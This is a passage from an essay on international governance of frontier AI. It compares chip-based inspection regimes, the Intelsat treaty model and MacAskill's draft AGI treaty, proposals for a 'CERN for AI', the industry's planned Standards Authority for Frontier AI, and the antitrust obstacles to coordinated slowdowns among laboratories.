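Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, works out both models in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in 2025). An International AI Agency would check that each country properly regulates its largest training runs (the computation that produces a model). A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then bar exports of advanced AI chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. He also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in a joint public-private project. Agreements with adversaries would come last, so the project would resemble the wartime partnership more than the Baruch Plan. Britain's experience suggests that the allies should secure their rights in American law before they contribute.

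AI is easier to inspect in one respect because it depends on advanced chips. Barnard and colleagues thought atomic energy could be controlled because every route to a bomb needed uranium. They wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Belfield gives advanced chips a similar role in controlling AI. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control list, but only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in producing AI chips. The largest training runs would also be hard to hide, because they might need 5 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of the biggest nuclear power plants.

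Inspectors might not need to see a company's secrets. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that a chip is being used for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

The comparison with uranium holds only while frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power in a few places. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his case. A finished model is also a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Even a perfect count of chips would not solve the problem that the consultants could not solve in 1946, because the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions, design weapons or improve the next model. As Rendall and colleagues observe, AI cannot be counted as easily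 as planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. An inspectorate would need staff about as expert as the laboratories' own, and the laboratories can presumably pay such people more.

Of the differences between atomic energy in the 1940s and AI today, commercial value most changes the bargain. Atomic energy had hardly any market then, so a government that accepted the Baruch Plan would have given up little commercially. AI is already a major business, mostly in private hands, and joint ownership would require governments to buy out or expropriate some of the world's most valuable companies. Inspection avoids that expense, but the 1946 worry that foreigners would learn industrial secrets is much more serious for AI firms, whose secrets are their main asset.

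A treaty that offered access in return for restraint would also be harder to balance for AI than for nuclear technology. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still have all the electricity it wants, but if it gives up frontier AI, it may lose both income and military strength. If it gets the best models in exchange, it gets much of the capability that the treaty was supposed to limit. More warheads add little once a nuclear power can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which more AI capability would add little.

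Chips are still a stronger inducement than reactors were, because a country without them cannot train large models or run many copies of one. But the supplier could stop selling, as the United States stopped sharing atomic information in 1946. Countries that expect this will want to make their own chips, and each new manufacturer would make it harder to enforce an agreement based on controlling the supply.

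## Intelsat, and a proposal to build AGI the same way

The Baruch Plan could not work without the Soviet Union. In the 1960s the United States set up an international organisation to own another strategically important technology, communications satellites, without waiting for Soviet agreement. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first worldwide network of these satellites. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks governments could build AGI in much the same way, and in January 2026 he published a draft treaty to do it.

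### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built the network alone. It had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and none of its allies came close to matching its technology. Yet in August 1962 Congress passed a law committing the country to a joint system, before anyone had consulted the countries that were supposed to join. MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar explain the decision in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

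President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space. Two days after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, he asked his aides how to win the space race, and they proposed a moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States was behind in most of the race but ahead in communications satellites. Kennedy's government was also competing with the Soviet Union for influence in poor countries, and imposing a network on everybody would have hurt that effort.

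Without a government plan, satellite communication would probably have become a private monopoly. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build its own satellite network. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so the network would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations to track them. Most calls went between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anywhere else. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, though AT&T's network would probably have been ready sooner. The armed forces also preferred geostationary satellites because their ground stations could be portable.

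The United States also needed other countries' cooperation. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and an international body, in which each country had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies. The comparison with AGI is probably weakest here, because a country could use AGI at home, while a telephone network is of little use to a country with nobody to call. A country with AGI would want foreign customers and might need foreign suppliers, but the system would run without them.

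The interim agreements were ready in August 1964, only two years after the act of Congress. American officials had kept the talks out of the United Nations because they feared the Soviet Union would stall them there and poor countries would demand one vote each. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc instead. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when everybody expected its lead to be smaller, in return for good terms at the start.

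### Money, information and votes

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the full terms. Each member's quota, based on estimates of its international telephone traffic, set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The planners expected to spend $200 million. Britain's quota was 8.4%, so it owed $16.8 million and would own 8.4% of the satellites.

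Everyone who used the satellites, including members, paid charges that covered the running costs, repaid the original investment and provided a return on it. The repayments and returns went to investors according to their quotas. In effect, members that used the network more than their quotas implied paid those that used it less.

Members also got technical information. They could use any invention from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free, but only for the shared network. The agreement excluded rockets from this sharing, presumably because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also launch a warhead. The United States therefore did not share the most dangerous part of the technology, even in a commercial project with friendly countries.

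A private American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), managed the system. Congress had provided for COMSAT in the 1962 act. Telephone companies and other carriers owned half of the company and the general public owned the other half, and the U.S. president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT chose the contractors, but needed the members' approval for any contract above $500,000. Because it also cast the American votes, it helped supervise its own management of the system.

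Forethought gives the American share of the votes as 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The list of quotas in the agreement has 61%, which fits the minimum better. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, diluting everybody else in proportion, and 83% of 61% is about 50.6%. (With 60.1%, the United States could have fallen just below half.)

Ordinary business needed only a simple majority, so the United States, with 61% of the votes, could decide it alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision had a stricter rule, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the charges for using the network and COMSAT's fee. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points, which in 1964 meant a total of 73.5%. These decisions therefore needed the support of both the United States and some of the other members, who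 held 39% between them.

Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so even with their support the United States needed another four points from Europe. But if sixty days passed without a decision on the type, budget, contracts or launches for the first network, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly what those three countries had. Britain, with 8.4%, fell just short of supplying it alone. The Europeans could therefore delay the first network but could not stop it as long as the other three backed the Americans. They could, however, hold out indefinitely on charges or on the terms for new members.

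Members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because a government that knows it would lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand.

### From monopoly to private company

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. Its network reached every continent in 1969, in time for people around the world to watch the moon landing. The agreement had aimed for late 1967, but a delay of about two years was modest for a system nobody had built before. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, only in 1971, and it stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade.

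The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, and lost a good deal of influence as a result. The permanent agreement (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981) took effect in February 1973. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. A proposal could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors regardless of their votes. The United States therefore needed at least three allies to block a proposal. COMSAT also had to hand over management of the network by 1979, but by then the United States already had the kind of network it had wanted.

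The permanent agreement required Intelsat to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service, on busy Atlantic routes and in countries with very little traffic alike. Before satellites, people in neighbouring developing countries sometimes had to call each other through London over a poor radio link. By the late 1990s Intelsat served almost every populated place on earth. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) says many poorer members had come to depend on it as their only link to the rest of the world. When competition later forced prices down on the profitable routes, the uniform rates meant that countries with no competing service also paid less. *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (Johnson, 1988) says Intelsat was important to American foreign policy because it spread benefits to developing countries.

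It is less clear how much money poor countries saved. *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*, a mid-1990s White House paper by government economists who wanted more competition, suggested that any subsidy to these countries was probably small, and that the same amount in cash would have helped them more. Intelsat's uniform price was a wholesale price, and each country's telephone company, usually a state monopoly, could charge callers what it liked. These companies also received Intelsat's returns, which averaged 15.9% a year between 1973 and 1991. Poor countries got a connection on equal terms, but their citizens did not necessarily get cheap calls. If an AGI project offered every government the same price, citizens would still depend on their own government to pass on the benefit.

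In November 1984 President Reagan declared that the national interest required separate satellite systems to compete with Intelsat, the organisation the United States had founded. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in any such system between the United States and Europe. According to Katkin, all 109 members except the United States supported it. American regulators still licensed a competitor, PanAmSat, which launched its first satellite in 1988. Under the 1971 agreement, members could object to a rival system that would do Intelsat "significant economic harm", but they probably had no way to stop a country that ignored their objections.

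Undersea fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic. By 1999 there were more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit, and Intelsat owned fewer than twenty of them. Its director general told Congress that he had to seek consensus among 143 members while his competitors just acted. With strong American encouragement, the members decided in 1999 to privatise Intelsat, and in 2000 Congress threatened to shut it out of much of the American market if it did not follow through. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in 2005. A small treaty organisation remained to protect the poorest users, whose contracts generally fixed their prices until at least 2013.

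MacAskill and Hadshar concentrate on the early years, when Intelsat did roughly what its founders wanted. The later years matter just as much to any country considering a minority share in an American-led project. In 1985 the United States was alone against 108 other members, and it went ahead anyway and suffered no obvious consequences.

### Intelsat for AGI

In 2025, MacAskill and Hadshar argued that Intelsat was an unusually realistic model for a joint AGI project if governments wanted one, but they did not recommend such a project. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively favours one and sets out its terms. Others would rather copy CERN, the European physics laboratory, but MacAskill and Hadshar think a commercial model suits AGI better because people will mostly use it commercially.

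MacAskill's project has nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is even more essential, but he leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization.

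The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise do. Members would agree not to train any other model using more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved it and inspectors could check that it was not learning to automate AI research to any great extent. Members could therefore still train large models for other purposes.

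MacAskill's main aim is to give the project a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while, so that it can slow down or pause when AI starts to improve itself. He accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. Any big lead may tempt countries left far behind to steal the technology or attack, so MacAskill would give them benefits they could lose. Countries that stop training frontier models and refrain from aggression against members would be "in good standing". They could buy access to models and AI products and would receive a share of the profits, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

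The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would get 10% free, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. The remaining 23% would be offered for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

If the project made $3 trillion in profit in a year, like the company in the invented example near the beginning, the American share would come to about $4,600 per American and the other founders' share to about $1,100 per citizen, before subtracting what their governments had invested. If the free shares all went to countries outside the founding group, and all of those countries were in good standing, a person in India would get about $21, compared with the $250 that the company in the example paid everybody. Small countries would get far more per person than India, because half of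 the money from the free shares would be divided without regard to population. A country of 100,000 people would receive around $8,000 per person.

Most of the world would thus get less from this collaborative project than from a generous monopolist, although the project's promise might be easier to enforce. Outsiders would have little power to enforce it, because only countries that had supplied more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, and free shares would not count toward that 1%.

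### The two-thirds rule

Votes are allocated by equity, so the United States, with 52%, could take ordinary decisions alone. MacAskill intends this because it makes the project quicker and more attractive to Washington. A few major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and so require support from allies. These include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values and loyalties, when to deploy it or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, and how to amend the treaty.

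If every share carries a vote, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a proposal. The eight hold just under 2% each on average, so one with an average share could block any proposal that had no support outside the group. If only the founders vote, the United States has 52 votes out of 67, or about 78%, and can pass a proposal without any of the others.

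Under the draft treaty, which matches neither case, other member countries can vote with the shares they buy, but companies and individuals cannot. It is unclear whether the free shares carry votes. The draft sets votes in proportion to equity, which suggests that they do, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for countries in good standing. American voting power therefore depends on whether the free shares carry votes and on who buys the 23%.

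| Who can vote | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Founders, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing (companies buy the 23%) | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | None |

Since the shares go on sale in stages, the project would start in one of the two bottom rows of the table. The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself until other countries bought enough of the equity. They would have to buy more than one percentage point if the free shares carry votes, and more than eleven if they do not. American companies could also buy shares to keep foreign governments from getting the votes.

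MacAskill's summary of the plan includes another safeguard, which would work regardless of who buys the shares. Major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, counting each country once. The United States would have to persuade five allies, and any four could block it. This is the real check on American power, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Because treaty amendments count as major decisions, the United States could at first rewrite the whole treaty by itself.

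The omission is presumably a mistake, since it would defeat the plan's purpose. The 1964 agreement avoided the problem by requiring a margin over the largest member's votes instead of a fixed proportion of the total, so COMSAT always needed another member's support, however large its share was.

### Stopping the United States from taking over

Votes would not help the allies much if the United States ignored them, as it did in 1985. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. He therefore wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the data centres. He would also encrypt the model's weights and distribute the parts among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

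He suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Its simplest version lets any two people in a group recover a secret number together, but nobody can recover it alone. A straight line is drawn that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and each person gets a different point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the number, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line and so reveal the number. To require six of the nine founders, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. The secret number could be the key that decrypts the model.

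This protects a model in storage better than one in use. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy it. Special hardware might prevent this, but the allies would have to trust whoever installed it. Kill switches have a similar weakness, since they are useful only if the host country cannot disconnect them first.

If the switches did work, New Zealand would be able to turn off some of the most valuable machines in the world. MacAskill concedes in a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that the United States plausibly would not accept this. He mentions a milder version, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The allies could then punish an American takeover by shrinking the project but could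 not stop it.

### Why the United States might join

Cost is the simplest reason. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A tenth of the shares are free, so the investors who buy the other 90% have to cover the whole cost. If all of those shares sold, the United States would pay about $580 billion towards such a run and receive 52% of the profits. It would save about $420 billion and give up nearly half the profits. A government confident that it could build AGI alone would probably refuse, because AGI should be worth many times what it costs. The offer would appeal more to a government that was unsure whether the investment would pay off, or that could not get its legislature to approve a trillion dollars.

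The allies have more to offer than they did in 1964. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC play roles in the chip industry that nobody else can currently fill, and a joint project could give the United States priority access to their products. It could also attract researchers who would refuse to help one country dominate the rest. If persuasion failed, the allies could threaten to withhold equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, or build their own competitor, as European countries did with Airbus. MacAskill also lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the possible threats. He admits that many of these moves seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed superintelligence was close.

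Of these, the chip equipment seems to give the allies the most leverage. It resembles the uranium that got Britain back into the atomic partnership in 1948, and like the uranium, it would lose its value once the United States had enough chips or could make its own. The allies would therefore do better to form a coalition early, as MacAskill recommends and as the Europeans did for Intelsat.

MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as on the scale of electricity than to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. If they compare it to electricity, they would care mainly about sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they would give up far more to stay in control, but the allies would also be more frightened and their threats more believable. He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case.

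### The objections and the author's doubts

The founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it only as the best that the United States might accept. A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he thinks governments are less likely to agree to one, and that the Security Council could paralyse it. If China is left out, it may race to build AGI, and preventing such a race is a large part of the project's purpose. The offer of good standing helps only if China would rather have a small share of American-led AI than a chance of building its own.

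Secrets would also be harder to keep with more governments involved. Intelsat could share its technical information freely because most of it was not dangerous, and even then American export rules kept it from getting some military satellite technology. AGI would matter far more to armed forces. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access only to a small founding group. This is sensible, but it makes the other members more like customers than partners. But a government project might protect its models better than private companies do now.

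Bureaucracy might let competitors catch up, or lead to bad decisions when a mistake could mean losing control of the AI. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill tries to limit it. He describes his core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions and letting the United States run the rest. Intelsat's record supports this approach, since it moved quickly when the United States controlled most decisions and slowly once its managers needed consensus among more than a hundred members. But the approach would leave nearly everything the project does from day to day under one country's control, and if a model could act in the world within hours, decisions that look routine might turn out to matter most.

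Compared with regulated private companies, a single project would reduce racing but concentrate power and probably reduce innovation. It would also be harder to start than Intelsat was, because private companies own the leading AI models and almost all the chips, whereas governments had already paid for much of the early satellite technology and the American government controlled all the rockets. Bostrom's worry that treaties take too long also applies, although the Intelsat talks took only two years.

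MacAskill also borrows the idea of an interim agreement. Under his draft, members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The equivalent promise in 1964 was credible partly because everybody expected the American lead to shrink. If AGI makes the leading country stronger every year, the United States will have less reason to give anything up by then. The allies should probably try at the start to get the permanent terms they need, even if this slows the talks.

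MacAskill is not confident in the plan and expects many of its details to be wrong. His research group does not currently plan to develop it further. He has also become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have fairly muted effects, and that companies will solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly that can pause development. He published the draft because some shock might suddenly make governments want an international project, and they would then have little time to design one. Anyone using the draft would first need to restore the missing requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

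## Merging the leading laboratories: proposals for a CERN for AI

Scientists who want governments to build AI jointly point to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, more often than to Intelsat.

### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, largely because none of them could afford to match American particle accelerators alone. It now has about 25 members, and each pays in proportion to its national income. Germany pays the most, roughly a fifth of a budget of well over a billion Swiss francs a year. But each country has one vote on the governing council, so Germany has only about 4% of the votes. Intelsat, by contrast, weighted votes by investment.

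CERN builds and runs the accelerators. Universities and institutes in many countries design the detectors, pay much of their cost and analyse the data. The United States is not a member, yet Americans are one of the largest national groups of physicists working there. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so countries that pay nothing can use them too.

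A CERN for AI appeals to people who worry about an AI race because, at CERN, countries that had recently been at war have shared an expensive machine for decades, and nobody owns the discoveries. Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, still competed with CERN to find the Higgs boson. But enmity, in the terms of the race model, was low, because when they lost they could read CERN's papers.

CERN's members can share their results openly because discoveries such as the Higgs boson have no commercial or military use. CERN also gave away the World Wide Web in 1993, despite its enormous commercial value, but its members would probably have been more reluctant if the web could also have been used to design weapons. A joint AI project that published its best models would make them available to any government or criminal, so it would have to give up open publication, the most attractive of CERN's rules.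 It would then need to decide who gets access, and CERN's experience offers little guidance on that.

A CERN for AI would also need far more money than CERN does if it were to carry out the largest training runs. Belfield estimates that the largest runs possible by 2030 would require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. At its present budget, CERN would take more than a century to spend $200 billion.

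### Four different projects

People use "CERN for AI" and similar labels for projects that have little in common.

The most drastic proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and the governments that signed up would ban all other work on it. Companies could still make narrow systems, which do one kind of task. The consortium would be highly secure and would share the benefits equitably among its signatories. Its secrecy and legal monopoly make it more like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 than CERN. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside whether governments would agree to such a ban and how they would enforce it, the same questions over which the 1946 plan failed. Miotti now campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, which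 in effect keeps the consortium's ban without its laboratory.

European proposals usually would not ban private development. A network of AI researchers now called CAIRNE has been asking for a public laboratory since 2018, and in January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed plan for one. It estimated the cost at roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years. Governments would oversee the laboratory, industry would take part, and private developers would carry on as before. Such a laboratory might produce more trustworthy AI and make Europe less dependent on American companies, but it would not stop a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a strong team usually makes the race more dangerous. A weak team would not add to the danger, but it would do little for Europe's independence.

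In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) focus more on countries that cannot build advanced AI. They propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would obtain or develop advanced systems and help poorer countries use them. One precedent they cite is Gavi, which uses money from richer governments and charities to pay for vaccines in poor countries. They see two main difficulties. A system that helps a hospital may also help somebody make a weapon, and people without electricity, internet connections or training would gain little from access to a model.

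Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for a different proposal, an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety research. This is probably the best use of the comparison, because developing methods for keeping AI under control is more like scientific research than like making a commercial product. However, the project would depend on companies letting outsiders study their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the dangerous systems are.

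Belfield's allied partnership comes closest to an actual merger. The United States and its allies would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and then fold the remaining frontier projects into it. He argues that the result would be more legitimate and secure than a project run by a technology company or a single state, and less likely to provoke other countries. The pilot is sensible because governments could find out whether they work well together before putting their best laboratories into the project. But companies still outside it would have a strong reason to hurry in the meantime.

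| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member governments | Member governments | Signatories |
| European public laboratory | Mostly European governments | Those governments, with some industry money | Mainly European researchers, companies and public bodies |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies in partnership | Mostly rich governments and charities, if it follows Gavi | Countries that cannot build their own |
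| Allied partnership | The United States, with allies and companies | The same governments and companies | The partners first, with wider sharing intended |

Europe has mostly paid for computers. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it from private investors. It included €20 billion for a few "gigafactories", very large computing centres that the Commission described as akin to a CERN for AI. By October 2025 the EU had also chosen 19 smaller "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers. Their users share machines, as CERN's do, but they are not building one system together. The nearest thing to a joint laboratory is RAISE, a "virtual institute" for AI in science that the Commission launched in November 2025 with €107 million. That is about a third of one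 per cent of what the Brussels think tank thought a CERN for AI would need.

### What Hassabis has proposed

Altman named the merger of the leading laboratories after Hassabis, who has said he would have liked something similar. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* describes an interview in which Hassabis told the journalist Cleo Abram that in his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked through the last stages of AGI together in a "CERN-like effort", making sure they understood each step. He thought this might have taken a decade or two longer but would have been worth the delay.

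Some of the benefits would have come sooner, because Hassabis would have released specialised systems along the way, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He hoped such tools would lead to cures for cancer and new sources of energy. This is a good answer to the complaint that a slow joint project would keep AI from sick people, though it was easier to give before general-purpose models became so useful to scientists.

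In early 2025 Hassabis still advocated a CERN for AGI, together with an inspectorate like the IAEA and an overseeing body of many countries. Altman's staff, by contrast, heard the merger of labs and the inspectorate described as alternative outcomes.

Hassabis's latest proposal is much more modest. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he asks the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI and does not mention CERN. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States.

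The essay goes further in one sentence, which would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough. That would serve part of the purpose of a merger without anybody giving up a company. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reports that in private talks he compared the body's eventual international role to the IAEA's.

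Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Among his rivals, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, Fortune (2026) reported. Perhaps unsurprisingly, they preferred it to a merger, since it would leave each of them in charge of his own company.

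### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then began to set up such a body themselves. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would set common standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

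The companies would therefore share rules, and presumably some information about what has gone wrong. Each would still train its own models on its own chips, decide who may use them and keep the profits. Every arrangement in the table leaves less under private control. Even safety would be under collaborative control only if the authority's decisions were binding, and by late September nobody had set out how it would enforce them.

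Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. But as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note, a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan reports that they gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

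Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta and Nvidia have complained that the plan would shield the largest laboratories. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has similarly accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

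Certification favours companies that can afford it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process, while start-ups do not. Hassabis's proposal avoids much of this problem by exempting every model below the frontier. A start-up would face the tests only once its model was good enough to compete with the leaders. But that is when the leaders would most like to delay it, and under his plan the frontier laboratories would at first be consulted on the tests it had to pass. The independent board members he wants would therefore matter a great deal, as would the government supervision that the companies have since done without.

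Meta can afford any number of tests, so it is more likely to be worried about who writes them. Nvidia supports some forms of cooperation. In July 2026 it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which now lists more than 100 companies and develops shared tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) notes that Microsoft and the French developer Mistral belong to it but that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that each company is responsible for releasing its products safely and that a coordinated pause is the wrong approach, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Within days he added that laboratories unable to make their models safe should be shut down. A pause would presumably also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

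### The antitrust problem

Gomez's word "cartel" raises a legal question, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge most cooperation by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal whatever the reasons for them. A court might well decide that laboratories which agreed to develop AI more slowly had restricted output.

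Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. The society argued that the lowest bidder would cut corners and build unsafe structures, much the same argument people now make about racing AI laboratories. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend themselves by arguing that competition was bad.

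The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow down with a promise to invest together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which is much easier to defend. Another American statute gives joint research ventures some protection, so a shared safety laboratory like the one Ho and colleagues describe might be fairly secure legally.

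Officials doubt that AI companies need special treatment under antitrust law. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning could cover dangerous flaws in models, incident reports and defences. That reasoning is much less likely to cover agreements about release dates, the size of training runs or the pace of research. Amodei has therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for one just to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have also approached Congress and regulators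 about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that new regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He has a point, since the two together would let the incumbents keep newcomers out and stop competing with each other. But current law readily allows rivals to warn each other about a flaw, which does little to change their incentives. It puts them at legal risk if they agree to stop cutting corners to get ahead, even though the race models imply that they should.

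Friendly officials could not remove the legal danger, because government guidance only explains how an agency will use its own discretion, and private parties can still sue. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow down progress. A full merger of the three leading laboratories would also have to satisfy the separate law against mergers that substantially reduce competition, and it is hard to see how it could. Congress could pass an exemption, but then politicians would decide on the merger and could attach their own conditions, so the laboratories cannot carry out the "Demis plan" by themselves.

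### Would a merged laboratory work?

CERN's council approved its biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and the first beams did not go round it until 2008. Whether such slowness is a fault depends mostly on whether competitors have to stop as well. Hassabis would reply that going slowly is the purpose. That is a fair answer for the Multinational AGI Consortium, where nobody else may build advanced AI in the meantime, but a European laboratory without a ban would fall behind. The plans that most need a ban give the least detail on how to get one.

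CERN publishes its results, so it is a poor guide to preventing leaks. A merged laboratory's security should be compared with that of private AI companies. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and says that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Moving all the largest training runs to a few heavily guarded sites might well improve security, but a single theft would then give the thief the best model in the world.

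I find the loss of varied approaches harder to answer.

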